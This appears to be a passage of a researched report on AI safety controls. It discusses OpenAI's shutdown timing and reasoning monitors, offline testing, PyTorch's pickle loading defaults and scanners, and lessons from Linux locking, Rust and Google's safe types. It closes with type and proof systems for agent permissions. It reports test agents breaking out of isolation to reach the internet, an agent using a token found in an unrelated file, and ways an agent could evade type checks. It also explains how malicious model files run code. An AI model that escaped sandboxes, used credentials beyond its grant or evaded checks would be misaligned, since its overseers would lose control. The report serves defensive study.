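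The 35 seconds start at the halt order, so they exclude the time needed to notice a problem and decide to act. OpenAI's August rules aimed for an alert within 30 minutes, then gave staff another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so a job could run for about an hour before anyone ordered a halt. The new automatic stop is meant to remove that delay, but an automatic stop also failed in September. If the new stop had worked that day, the model would have been online for about 16 minutes instead of two and three-quarter hours. OpenAI can easily test the shutdown by triggering the alarm on harmless jobs, but it would have to keep doing so because an unused shutdown system can break without anyone noticing.

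OpenAI also calculates that its new monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. This is encouraging but somewhat circular, because OpenAI improved the monitors' ability to recognise these kinds of behaviour while investigating the incident. An alert alone would not have been enough, since staff had already received a relevant one on 27 June and let the test continue.

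The safety cases are hard to judge so far. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation, but described full safety cases as something to build towards. A required document is still a convention unless something prevents a run from starting without it. Even so, the requirement can make someone write down that a test has no route to the internet and attach the evidence.

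Outside checks are only beginning. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company.

### How much connectivity a realistic test needs

The main objection to offline testing is that it may underestimate what a model could do in a real attack, because real attackers can download tools, read documentation and rent servers. The developer may then release the model with weak safeguards. Raftari accepts that some of the proposed controls could make hacking tests less realistic.

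Isolation can also prompt a model to attack the boundary if its task requires internet access. The first attempt OpenAI recorded, on 8 May, came from an agent that had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive. The agent had no internet access, so OpenAI had unintentionally given it an impossible task. Taking a training environment offline without checking whether its tasks still work could produce many more cases like this.

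Much of the connectivity that tests need is only for reading, though, and staff can copy the material in advance. For example, they can fill a package server before the test and then disconnect it, instead of letting it fetch packages on request. This removes the route to the outside, but an agent cannot get a tool that nobody thought to include. For accounts and other services, Raftari proposes simulated versions and decoy domains. The exercise in the UK test did not require GPT-5.6 Sol's unsanctioned actions, so it would still have been solvable if they had been blocked.

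Some tests will still need a live connection, for example to measure whether a model can run an attack through rented servers. Allowing one seems defensible for a small number of closely watched runs with a short list of permitted destinations, although Cowork's leak showed that even a permitted destination can be misused. It is much harder to defend for routine training, which has too many runs for people to watch each one.

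Whatever network connection a test environment has, testers can give agents less reason to probe its boundary by checking that tasks are solvable and letting an agent report that it is stuck. Raftari predicts that letting agents report this would reduce probing on unsolved tasks with little effect on solvable ones, but nobody has tested this. Testers would need to set the reward for an honest report carefully. If the report earns nothing, an agent trained to maximise its score still gains by trying to cheat, and if it earns too much, the agent will give up on hard tasks it could have solved.

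## Loading model files: from a warning to a safe default

Some model files run code as soon as a program opens them, so a model can do damage before it answers a prompt. Developers download such files from strangers every day, mostly from Hugging Face, which hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026 according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026). For years, their main protection was advice to load only files they trusted. PyTorch, the leading software library for developing models, has since replaced that advice with a default setting that blocks most of the danger.

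### How opening a file runs code

The risky files use *pickle*, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for a small virtual machine that rebuilds the saved object. Most instructions only put numbers, text and lists in place, but one kind imports a Python function by name and another calls it, as *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains. Pickle needs both because some objects can be rebuilt only by a function from the library that made them.

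When a library saves a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, the file may contain one instruction to import the library's rebuilding function and another to call it with certain arguments. An attacker can keep both instructions but name a function that runs shell commands instead. Python then runs the attacker's command while loading the file, so checking the finished object is too late to prevent the attack.

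*Beyond F1* (2026) notes that Python's documentation warns that loading untrusted pickle data can run arbitrary code. People have publicised the danger since at least 2011. The warning is a convention that is hard to follow because many users never call pickle themselves and don't know that a library is doing it for them. Researchers have found pickle models on Hugging Face that steal credentials or give an attacker remote control of the machine.

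### PyTorch's change of default

PyTorch's function for opening saved models, `torch.load`, uses pickle. In late 2022, version 1.13 added an option called `weights_only`, which switches to a restricted loader that can import only a short list of types and functions, enough to rebuild a model's weights. The code change that introduced it, PyTorch's *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load` (#86812)*, left the option off by default, so it protected only people who knew to turn it on.

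PyTorch (2024) released version 2.4 on 24 July 2024. In this version, `torch.load` printed a warning that a malicious file could run code and that the default would change, unless the caller had set `weights_only`. Some people who saw the warning could do little about it. In *About Whisper open source and "weights_only=False*, a user of OpenAI's speech recognition program asks about a warning that appeared at every installation and came from a line in Whisper's own code. Lightning AI, which makes a popular training library, set its tests to ignore the message.

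The notice did give maintainers time to adapt. In September 2024, njzjz (2024), a developer of the simulation package DeePMD-kit, found that its saved models included a learning rate in a number format that the restricted loader rejects. The project first changed how it saves models and left the stricter loading for a later release.

That November, PyTorch switched the default in its daily test builds. *BC-Breaking Change*, the announcement by mikaylagawarecki, cites a recent case in which an intern at ByteDance attacked a large training cluster, partly by hiding malicious code in model checkpoints. Advice to load only trusted files does little against such an attack, since engineers naturally trust their own company's checkpoints. PyTorch (2025) released version 2.6 on 29 January 2025, with `weights_only` on by default. The option had existed for more than two years by then, but users had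 seen the warning for only about six months.

### What broke, and who opted out

Files that hold plain weights load as before. Files that hold a whole model object now fail to load, and files with NumPy arrays or custom types fail until the user adds those types to the permitted list.

Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular Hugging Face repositories that offered models only as pickle files. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model needed something the restricted loader forbids. People downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in a month. The failures are probably concentrated in a few projects. In a separate test on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries, the restricted loader rejected 95, all from four libraries: flair, PyAnnote and two versions of the image recognition software YOLO.

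Maintainers have a strong reason to disable the restricted loader when all their library's models fail under it. Flair's maintainers did so in the library's loading function, so anyone who opens a flair model gets the old behaviour without having chosen it. Nobody appears to have counted how many other projects have done the same. The 15.4% reflects the pressure to opt out, but some of those projects may have changed their files instead, as DeePMD-kit did.

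PyTorch makes it easy to opt out of the safe default. When a file fails to load, the error message first suggests setting `weights_only` to false, which "will likely succeed", but warns users to do this only if they trust the file. The second suggestion is safer because it permits only the function or type that caused the failure. For old files that contain a whole model, PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* even recommends turning the protection off.

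The original convention applies again to those files, but the exception is now a line of code that a reviewer or lint rule can find. A company can also set an environment variable that forces the restricted loader on every call, even where a library has switched it off. A second variable does the opposite, but it affects only calls that don't specify a setting, so it can't undo a developer's explicit choice of the safe mode. Running a test suite with the first variable set would also be an easy way to find hidden opt-outs.

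### Flaws in the restricted mode

The restricted mode was itself unsafe until the release that made it the default. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry published in a public vulnerability database in April 2025, describes a critical flaw that let a malicious file run code in version 2.5.1 and earlier even with `weights_only` on. Version 2.6.0 fixed it. The advisory, reproduced in Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434*, credits Ji'an Zhou with discovering the flaw and notes that PyTorch's documentation had treated this mode as safe. The flaw was worst for careful users, who might have turned the option on and then opened files they would otherwise have avoided.

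In October 2025 PyTorch documented the limits of `weights_only`. It now describes the mode as narrowing the opportunities for attack, and warns that a file might still crash the program or corrupt its memory, a fault that memory-safe languages largely prevent. Memory corruption soon proved a real risk. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* records a flaw that let a crafted file corrupt memory in the restricted mode and potentially run code. PyTorch fixed it in version 2.10.0, but a better default reaches only people who upgrade, and Debian's tracker still lists the PyTorch packages in two of its releases as vulnerable, one of them based on version 2.6.0.

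### Formats that leave out the code

Hugging Face took a different approach with *safetensors*, a file format first released in September 2022, according to *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025). The format stores a model's weights and has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so an attacker can't put one in the file. A safetensors loader could still have a bug, but it does far less than a pickle loader, and independent auditors have reviewed the format. Since version 2.13, PyTorch (2026) can open safetensors files directly with `torch.load`, which removes one small reason to stay with pickle.

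The drawback is that the weights alone are not a working model. The code that defines how to compute with them has to come from either an installed library or the model's author. If it comes from the author, the user again has to decide whether to run a stranger's code.

Avoiding pickle is not enough to make a format safe. Keras, another machine learning library, describes a model's structure in JSON, a plain data format, but the description could name Python functions for Keras to import and call. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) found six previously unknown flaws in Keras and in Skops, a format for models from the scikit-learn library. Each flaw let a model file run code. In one case, Keras ignored its `safe_mode` setting, without an error, when a user turned it on for a file in an older format. Keras has since fixed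 this failure of complete mediation.

Google's security team told the researchers that it no longer considered `safe_mode` a security boundary and that the name was perhaps a poor one. The name seems to influence people. Digregorio and colleagues asked 53 practitioners to rate their comfort with loading a shared model from 1 to 10. With `safe_mode` on, the average rose from 4.5 to 7.8, and the number worried about code execution fell from 44 to 8. For PyTorch's more neutrally named `weights_only`, the average rose only from 5.9 to 7.0. The survey was small and the two options work differently, so the name may not explain the whole gap.

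### How much pickle remains

In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3% of 10,023 similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The first figure includes old models and the second only new ones, so the difference doesn't measure a fall within one population. The methods also differed, since Kellas and colleagues identified formats by file extension, while Qin and colleagues checked doubtful files. Still, the contrast suggests that most developers of popular new models now avoid pickle.

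PyTorch's new default may have contributed, since users will complain to a publisher whose files fail to load. But major developers were already releasing their language models in safetensors or GGUF, a format built for fast loading, so the default's effect is hard to isolate.

Download figures make the risk from pickle files look greater than it is. Downloads of repositories with pickle files rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion a month over roughly two years to March 2025. About 1.7 billion of those were for repositories that also offered safetensors, and the count doesn't show which file people used. Some pickle files also don't contain model weights. People who adapt a language model often publish its weights in a safe format alongside a small pickle file of training settings.

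### Scanning pickle files

Hugging Face scans the remaining pickle files for dangerous content. Most scanners compare the functions a file imports with a list of forbidden or permitted ones. It is hard to decide which functions to list because harmless models use some of the same ones as attacks. For example, `getattr`, which looks up part of an object by name, appears in many YOLO models but can also be a step in an attack.

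The table shows how often scanners were wrong in two tests. Kellas and colleagues used 252 harmless and 84 malicious models, and Qin and colleagues used 959 harmless and 92 malicious ones. The last row gives PyTorch's restricted loader for comparison.

| Tool | Test | Files it failed to scan | Harmless models flagged or blocked | Malicious models missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Kellas and colleagues | Not reported | 6.3% | 10.7% |
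| ModelTracer | Kellas and colleagues | Not reported | 0% | 47.6% |
| ModelScan | Qin and colleagues | 20.7% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | Qin and colleagues | 1.7% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | Qin and colleagues | 1.1% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | Qin and colleagues | 0% | 0.7% | 0% |
| `weights_only` | Kellas and colleagues | Not applicable | 37.7% | 0% |

In Qin and colleagues' test, the error rates cover only the files that each scanner managed to read, which makes ModelScan look more accurate than it is. False alarms matter because malicious models are rare. If one file in 1,000 is malicious, PickleScan would raise about 287 false alarms for each real one, and users would soon ignore it. Hugging Face's own labels have this problem. Among 8,859 recent files with scan results, 2,998 were labelled "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Qin and colleagues inspected the 21 and found no malicious behaviour.

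DITTO does much better because it traces what the file would do with each function and uses a language model to judge the result. At the same rate of one malicious file in 1,000, it would raise about seven false alarms for each correct one. However, Qin and colleagues built both DITTO and the benchmark, and its accuracy depends on which language model it uses. With GPT-4.1-nano as the judge, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious models. The judge is also vulnerable to prompt injection, although DITTO resisted one simple attempt.

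Scanning can also result in a "Safe" label for a file that no scanner has checked. Digregorio and colleagues uploaded two malicious Skops files to Hugging Face, with its permission. None of the scanners supported the format, so both files received the label "Safe" when "Not checked" would have been accurate. The label matters because 39 of the 53 practitioners said they would feel more comfortable loading models from a site with scanners.

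Scanning is worth having for old files that nobody will convert. Safetensors is clearly better for new models, because a scanner has to recognise every dangerous use of pickle, while a safetensors file cannot contain any.

### Flags with alarming names

Some tools let a developer accept the danger by setting an option whose name describes it. The best-known option is `trust_remote_code` in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models. If a model needs code that the library doesn't include, Transformers can download Python files from the model's repository and run them with all the user's privileges, but only if the developer sets this option to true.

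This resembles PyTorch's opt-out, but the two differ in how often a developer needs the dangerous option.

| Arrangement | Example | What happens if the developer sets nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | `torch.load` in versions 2.4 and 2.5 | The file loads, and any code in it runs |
| Opt-in danger | `trust_remote_code` | A model that depends on its own code does not load |
| Safe default | `torch.load` since version 2.6 | Most files load safely, and the rest produce an error |
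| Danger cannot be expressed | safetensors | The weights load, and the file has no code to run |

A developer who wants a model with custom code usually has to set the flag or find another model, however alarming the flag's name is. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found 36,697 repositories with custom code on Hugging Face. They were only 1.74% of the total, but developers created up to 4,898 of them a month in 2025, compared with dozens a month in late 2022. None of the five model-sharing platforms in the study fully isolates this code. The usual scanners found nothing in it, but that is weak reassurance because they mainly examine saved model files.

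Siddiq and colleagues also read about 600 developer discussions of such flags. Many were about models that would not load, for example because another tool did not pass the flag on. Some developers thought the flag only allowed metadata to be loaded, so even a fairly explicit name doesn't guarantee that people understand what a flag does. Others refused to use the flag and copied the code into their own projects, which at least gave them a chance to read the code.

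A developer must set LangChain's `allow_dangerous_deserialization` flag to true before LangChain will load certain saved data that includes a pickle file, such as a local search index. This is required even for an index that the developer's own program has just saved. The flag therefore appears in a lot of harmless code, and a reviewer who finds it learns little about the risk.

No study seems to have measured how often projects set either flag. The closest evidence is from coding agents, where a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the mode that bypasses permission checks. People who find the safe setting inconvenient evidently choose the unsafe one despite its alarming name.

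A flag in a program also stays on after the code it covers changes. If someone takes over a model author's account and adds malicious code to the repository, a program with `trust_remote_code` on may run that code the next time it downloads the model. Developers can prevent this by specifying an exact version of the repository, but some developers in the discussions confused that setting with the trust flag.

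PyTorch has tightened a similar feature, `torch.hub`, whose functions used to download and run code from unfamiliar repositories with only a warning. Since version 2.11, from March 2026, they ask for confirmation first, according to the release notes in *pypi torch 2.11.0*. People may well read this prompt more carefully than Claude Code's permission prompts, because it appears much less often. But nobody is there to answer it when a program runs unattended, so the program's author will probably set `trust_repo=True` in advance.

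## Locking rules, memory safety and injection: evidence from older software

PyTorch's safe default for loading models is less than two years old, and many protections in agent tools are newer, so it is too early to tell whether a rule will erode or whether its enforcement will last. Older software has a longer history. Linux developers have relied on written locking rules for about two decades, and Google has spent more than ten years moving rules about memory and untrusted text into compilers and libraries.

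### Locking rules in the Linux kernel

An operating system's kernel runs many tasks at once, and two tasks that change the same data at the same moment can corrupt it. A *lock* prevents this if every task takes the lock before touching the data and releases it afterwards. In C, the language of most of the Linux kernel, nothing ties a lock to the data it protects. Code that doesn't take the lock still compiles, and it usually works until two tasks use the data at the same time. So developers write down which lock goes with which data, mostly in source comments, which can be vague. In the record that the kernel keeps for each file, called an *inode*, one comment lists two fields that a lock protects and adds "maybe i_size", the file's size.

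Lochmann, Schirmeier and colleagues (2019), in *LockDoc*, measured how closely the kernel follows such comments:

1. They modified Linux 4.10 to log every time it took or released a lock, and every time it created or deleted one of the data structures under study.
2. They ran this kernel in an emulator that recorded each read and write to those structures, while file-system tests kept it busy. A run that normally takes a few seconds took 34 minutes and produced about 27 million events.
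3. For each read or write, they worked out which locks the kernel held at that moment and in what order it had taken them.
4. They translated the documented rules by hand into a form that a program could check, and calculated how often the kernel complied with each one.

Holding extra locks did not count as a violation. Skipping a lock while the kernel was still setting up a structure did not count either, because no other task could reach the structure yet. The counts below are calculated from the percentages that Lochmann and colleagues report.

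| Data structure | Documented rules tested | Always followed | Sometimes followed | Never followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inode | 11 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| dentry | 22 | 6 | 14 | 2 |
| journal_head | 23 | 13 | 4 | 6 |
| journal_t | 30 | 17 | 10 | 3 |
| transaction_t | 29 | 23 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 115 | 61 | 37 | 17 |

The kernel always followed 61 of the 115 rules, or 53%. The abstract describes this as 53% of the variables with a documented rule, but the study counts reading and writing a variable as separate rules. The tests never exercised another 27 documented rules. The rule that "maybe" covered the file's size was one the kernel never followed when writing the size.

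Not all of the other 47% point to bugs. A single exception moves a rule out of the "always" column, and the kernel followed one of the "sometimes" rules in 98.1% of cases. Developers also skip locks on purpose, for example to read a single number quickly when a slightly old value does no harm. In three cases they had changed a variable to a type designed for use without a lock but left the old comment in place, so the code was fine and only the documentation was out of date.

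At least one gap was a real fault that developers already knew about. In a comment on the function that sets an inode's flags, they wrote that callers should hold a certain lock, acknowledged that at least one piece of code does not, and asked for a future in which "all code follows the locking convention!!" A kernel developer confirmed that the unprotected access was a bug after Lochmann and colleagues reported it.

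The study covers one version of Linux, so it shows the size of the gap but not whether it was growing. The gap may well be wider elsewhere in the kernel, since the researchers picked five relatively well documented structures and their tests ran only 31% to 43% of the lines in the relevant directories. Developers also had more to document each year, as the kernel's code grew by 73% and its use of one common type of lock by 81% over seven years of releases.

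LockDoc can also infer rules from behaviour, by looking for locks that the kernel holds in at least 90% of accesses. This takes less work than asking experts, but if most of the code breaks a rule, the tool records the violation as the rule. Anyone who tried to infer an agent's safety rules from its logs would have the same problem.

Linux does check some locking rules automatically. Two tasks that take the same two locks in opposite orders can wait for each other forever, and the kernel's built-in validator looks for such circular orders. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Runtime locking correctness validator*, it checks every locking sequence that occurs and can detect a dangerous order before any task gets stuck. Kernel developers maintain it and run it for debugging, because it slows the system down. It reports problems instead of preventing them, and covers only code that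 runs. It also doesn't track which lock protects which data, so the rules in the table still depended on comments.

### Memory safety in Android

A program is *memory-safe* if it only reads and writes memory that belongs to the data it is using. C and C++ leave this to the programmer, and a mistake can let an attacker take over the program. Java, Kotlin and Rust prevent most such mistakes through checks by the compiler and while the program runs. Around 2019 the Android team began to favour these languages for new code, and left most of the old code as it was. The table combines figures from Google (2022), Google (2024) and *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025).

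| Year | Memory-safety share of Android vulnerabilities | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 76% | 223 |
| 2022 | 36% | 85 |
| 2024 | 24% | 36, projected from 27 by September |
| 2025 | Below 20% | Not given |

The share overstates the improvement because it also falls when people report more vulnerabilities of other kinds. If the number of other vulnerabilities had stayed at its 2019 level (about 70, calculated from that year's figures), the memory-safety share in 2022 would have been about 55% instead of 36%. The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities is a better measure, and it fell by 84% in five years despite a slight rise in 2023. These flaws are also unusually dangerous, and in 2022 they made up 86% of Android's critical vulnerabilities.

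It may seem odd that new code could have this effect while most of Android was still in unsafe languages. Google's explanation is that vulnerabilities have a half-life, since people keep finding and fixing them in code that otherwise stays the same. Let B be the number of undiscovered memory bugs, u the number that developers add each year, and λ the average number of years before somebody fixes one. Then

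dB/dt = u − B/λ

If developers stop adding bugs, u is zero and B shrinks in proportion to e^(−t/λ). In Google's simulation λ is 2.5 years, so 1,000 hidden bugs would fall to about 135 after five years without any rewriting. Google's estimate that five-year-old code has 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code comes from this calculation. The longer lifetimes found in a broad study of open-source software give a factor of 3.4. Rewriting the oldest code first would therefore focus effort where the fewest bugs remain. However, the decay depends on people continuing to search for bugs.

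Other possible causes include a hardened memory allocator, several bug detectors and more automated testing, all of which Google added over the same years. In its 2022 post, Google acknowledged that correlation need not mean causation, but noted that other projects with the same tools saw no comparable shift. Rust was also only part of the change. In Android 13, released in 2022, Rust made up about 21% of the new code written in C, C++ or Rust, and much of the new code outside those three languages was in Java or Kotlin.

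Comparing languages directly gives stronger evidence. Vander Stoep puts the historical rate for Android's C and C++ at about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines. For Rust it is 0.2, based on one flaw in about five million lines. With only one flaw, that rate is very uncertain, but even the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is about 1.1 per million lines, about 900 times lower than for C and C++. The Rust code is also younger, so people have had less time to find its flaws. Even if they have found only one in ten, the difference is still about 500-fold.

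Google supported the change with training, tools for connecting Rust to C++, and a $1 million grant to the Rust Foundation. It shares the upkeep of the compiler with an open-source community. Rust now seems to save time. Rust changes spend about 25% less time in code review than C++ changes, and developers undo medium and large ones about a quarter as often. Some of this may reflect which tasks people choose to do in Rust, although Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size and many of the programmers work in both languages. A protection that also speeds up work has a good chance of lasting because people have little reason to switch it off, whereas many users switched off permission prompts.

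The compiler doesn't catch logic errors, such as an app showing a user's photos to the wrong person. It also doesn't check everything in Rust.

### Unsafe blocks

Some code has to do things that a compiler cannot verify, such as controlling hardware or calling a function written in C. Rust allows this inside a block marked `unsafe`. The compiler still makes most of its usual checks there, but the programmer has to ensure that the unchecked operations are safe. By custom, the programmer adds a comment that begins with "SAFETY" and explains why the operation is sound. The compiler does not check the comment, so safety within these blocks again depends on convention.

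In December 2025 such a comment turned out to be wrong in Binder, the part of the Linux kernel that lets Android programs communicate. Debian's *CVE-2025-68260* reproduces the comment, which states that an item is either in a particular list or in no list. Removing the item is safe in both cases, but it could also be in a different list, where another task might be changing the same pointers. The resulting corruption could crash the system. Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Rust Code Sees Its First CVE Vulnerability* reports that this was the first publicly catalogued vulnerability in the kernel's Rust code. It was a mistake about which tasks could touch which data, similar to those LockDoc looks for in C.

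Android's single Rust flaw was a *buffer overflow*, a write past the end of a block of memory, in an image-decoding library. Google caught it before any public release. Its hardened allocator would have prevented anyone from exploiting the flaw anyway, because the overflow would have hit one of the forbidden zones the allocator puts around large blocks of memory. The allocator also turned a silent error into a crash, which made the problem easier to notice. Google responded partly with a new training course on unsafe code, which is another convention. It is also trying to make the allocator mandatory for its partners.

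Even so, unsafe blocks have done much better than plain C. They hold about 4% of Android's Rust, or roughly 200,000 lines. At the historical rate for C and C++, that much code would have contained about 200 vulnerabilities. This may be partly because reviewers can find the blocks easily and give them extra attention. A project can also forbid unsafe code in an entire library with a single line.

However, a reviewer has to read the whole module, not only the marked lines. Kern (2025), in *Safe Coding*, gives the example of a list that stores its own length. An unsafe block reads an element after checking its position against that length. If ordinary code elsewhere in the module sets the length too high, the check can pass for a position beyond the last element, and the block then reads past the end of the list.

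### Injection in Google's web applications

Web applications often have to display text from strangers. Suppose a search page inserts the visitor's search term into its HTML unchanged. An attacker can put a small program in the term and send someone a link to the resulting page. The victim's browser then runs the program as if it came from the site. This attack is called *cross-site scripting*, or XSS. In *SQL injection*, the attacker's text becomes part of a database command instead.

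The traditional advice is to *escape* untrusted text, which means replacing special characters so that the browser or database treats them as ordinary text. Developers must remember to do this everywhere they use such text, and text in a link needs different escaping from text in a paragraph. The text may also have passed through several servers and databases, so the developer may not realise that a stranger wrote it.

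Google replaced the advice with types. Kern explains how this works for database commands. The usual query function accepts any string, and a string doesn't record where it came from, so the function can't tell a safe command from an attack. Google's version works as follows:

1. A small library defines a type called `TrustedSqlString`, and only that library can create values of it.
2. The library builds these values solely from text that appears in the program's own source code, which a visitor cannot change.
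3. The new query function accepts only this type. The visitor's search term travels separately, as data that the database never interprets as a command.
4. An automatic check rejects direct calls to the old function, except in files on a list that security experts control.

A developer who joins a visitor's text onto a command now gets a build error, even if they have never heard of SQL injection. The fourth step provides complete mediation because, without it, developers could still call the old function. Capability types for agents rely on the same idea, that only trusted code can create certain values.

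Wang, Bangert and Kern's *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile* describes six such types for web pages, including `SafeHtml` for page content and `SafeUrl` for links. Developers can also create safe values by passing untrusted text through a function that removes anything dangerous, or through a template that escapes it automatically. Another function converts any string, but a security expert must approve each use.

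According to Kern, hundreds of complex web applications built this way have together averaged less than one XSS report a year. Hundreds of applications that use the safe database functions have had no reported SQL injection in over a decade.

It is harder to show that the types caused this. In one product that Wang, Bangert and Kern studied, outside researchers reported ten XSS flaws of the relevant kind in the year before adoption, two during adoption and one in the year after. A drop that large would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, but the team volunteered early and may have improved in other ways too. The share of such flaws among serious reports also fell across the company, but Google was introducing other security measures at the same time. The most convincing evidence is that a growing share of the remaining flaws came from old code exempt from the checks, even as the amount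 of exempt code shrank. A general improvement in security would have helped old and new code alike.

The product's developers, a few dozen people, needed about a year to clean up most of their old code. After that, little extra work was needed. Over five months from October 2018, the security team received fewer than eight requests for exemptions a week on average, while the company made about 10,000 submissions involving JavaScript each week. A small group of experts maintains the libraries and checks for thousands of developers. Google keeps most of its code in one repository with one build system, which makes this much easier. A company whose teams each use their own tools would have to do more work.

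Google also tracked how far its code departed from the rule over time, whereas LockDoc measured this only once. Every few days, Google compiled all its JavaScript and counted the places that still broke the rule. The count fell steadily because the build blocked new violations while developers removed old ones. By the end of 2020, fewer than 1% of more than a million JavaScript files had an exemption, even though Google had kept adding checks.

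A developer can still give the compiler a false type for a value, and trusted source text can still point to an untrustworthy site. Google therefore also backs a browser feature called Trusted Types, which Kotowicz (2021, *Trusted Types*) describes as a runtime check that complements the build-time one. An analysis of flaws reported to Google found that Trusted Types would prevent at least 61% of XSS in the page's own scripts (Guðmundsson, 2021, *Eliminating XSS by adopting Trusted Types*).

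### Why agents are a harder case

Kern describes a way around `TrustedSqlString`. A programmer could rebuild untrusted input one character at a time, using matching characters from the source code. Each of those characters is trusted, so the result has the trusted type even if it contains an attack. Google accepts this gap because a well-meaning developer is unlikely to write something so obviously wrong. Kern says the method prevents honest mistakes but offers no assurance when the developers themselves may be malicious.

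An agent pursuing a goal can find such a gap without malice if it is free to keep trying after an action is blocked. The agent at PocketOS found a token in an unrelated file when its own credentials didn't work, and OpenAI's test agents reached the internet through a package server. A coding agent trying to make a program build could rebuild a string letter by letter, or move the offending line into an exempt file. Google's exemption figures date from 2018 to 2020 and describe human developers, who usually switch to the safe function named in the error message.

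Memory-safe languages and safe types have held up against attackers looking for ways around them, but those attackers controlled only the data that entered a program. An agent writes the commands, and sometimes the program as well. It is more like a customer of a cloud service that runs other people's code, and such services need isolation enforced by the operating system or a virtual machine as well as types. Types can still protect the tools an agent calls, provided the agent can't edit the tools or reach the database without them.

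The half-life of bugs doesn't apply to the model either. Old Android code gets safer because people fix its bugs and otherwise leave it unchanged. An agent composes new actions in every run, and its developer may replace the model within months, so its behaviour doesn't benefit from years of repairs. Repairs can accumulate in the sandbox and the tools, which is a good reason to put the rules there.

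Google's experts could study each request for an exemption because they saw so few, which Kern attributes to safe libraries that cover almost everything developers need. Claude Code's permission prompts were far more frequent, and people approved more than 90% of them. An agent's tools would have to cover almost everything it needs before anyone could study each exception as carefully.

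## Type systems and proofs for agent permissions

Several newer designs apply types, proofs or formal rules to an agent's actions as well as to the code developers write. They can be compared on a single task, in which an agent has to summarise a folder of private contracts without sending their contents out.

An ordinary sandbox handles this task badly because the agent needs permission to read the files and, if it runs on a cloud-hosted model, to contact that model. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues point out in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) that the leak is the flow of data from one permitted operation to the other. "Out" is also ambiguous. Some companies only want to keep the contracts from outsiders, while others don't want the model's provider to receive them either.

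### Code that does not compile if it leaks

Odersky and colleagues built TACIT, an MCP server through which an agent acts by writing small programs in Scala 3. The Scala compiler checks each program, and TACIT runs it only if it compiles. The program can reach files, the network and other software only through a library of about 1,000 lines.

In Scala, a capability is an ordinary value that gives access to something, such as an open file. The Scala compiler's *capture checking* records in a value's type which capabilities that value can use. A function that only turns one string into another is *pure* and has the type `String -> String`. If it also writes to a file called `outFile`, its type becomes `String ->{outFile} String`.

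TACIT puts the contents of private files in a wrapper called `Classified`. A program can process the contents only by passing a pure function to the wrapper's `map` method. In simplified form:

```scala
val contract = readClassified("secret/contract.txt")

contract.map(text => text.toUpperCase)     // compiles
contract.map(text => outFile.write(text))  // compiler error
```

Writing the text to a file fails because the function uses `outFile`, and the error message names that capability. The result is the same whether the agent misread the task, followed a planted instruction or set out to steal the file.

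The contracts task would go as follows:

1. The cloud model writes a program that requests access to the folder. The access lasts only for the block of code that requested it, and the compiler rejects any attempt to keep it for later.
2. The program reads the contracts, each in a `Classified` wrapper, and passes them to a separate model that the company trusts, such as one on its own computers.
3. The trusted model returns a summary, which is also wrapped.
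4. When the program prints the summary, the user's terminal shows the text, but the cloud model receives only `Classified(****)`.

The cloud model never receives the contracts, so this design works even for a company that distrusts the provider. An instruction hidden in a contract could still spoil the summary, because the trusted model reads the contract, but that model has no tools to carry out the instruction.

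Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a sample software project that contained API keys, a database and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with 10 planted instructions, and added 11 malicious requests for secrets, made either openly or under a false pretext.

| Model | Type protection | No leak, planted instructions | No leak, malicious requests | Ordinary tasks completed |
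|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | On | 120 of 120 | 11 of 11 | 99.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Off | 120 of 120 | 9 of 11 | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | On | 120 of 120 | 11 of 11 | 90.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Off | 117 of 120 | 3 of 11 | 88.3% |

Sonnet resisted all the planted instructions even without the protection, so they were too weak to test the protection with that model. Zero leaks in 262 protected runs would, taken alone, only put the leak rate below about 1.1%. The compiler's rule is the better reason to trust TACIT because it applies to programs nobody has tested. Without the types, Sonnet completed fewer tasks, partly because it sometimes stopped to warn the user about an attack and partly because it ran out of turns or time.

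### A proof that covers every action

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) verifies the agent framework instead of the agent's code. The framework is PocketFlow, which has about 100 lines, and the proof is in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker.

Dafny treats the model as a function with no body, which may return any action from a fixed list of types. The proof therefore holds even if the model is confused or hostile, and it doesn't depend on an estimate of how often the model misbehaves. The PocketFlow policy allows the agent to read files only below a chosen folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a set number of steps.

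Let s_i be the framework's state before step i, a_i the action the model chooses, and e_i the outside event that results, such as a file read. The theorem is that for every possible sequence of actions, and at every step i,

Π(s_i, a_i, e_i, s_{i+1}) is true

where Π is the policy. This needs two proofs. One shows that a simple model of the framework obeys the policy whatever actions it receives. The other shows that each step of a more detailed model matches a step of the simple one, with the same action, in a way that preserves the policy. A rejected action counts as a step with no outside effect.

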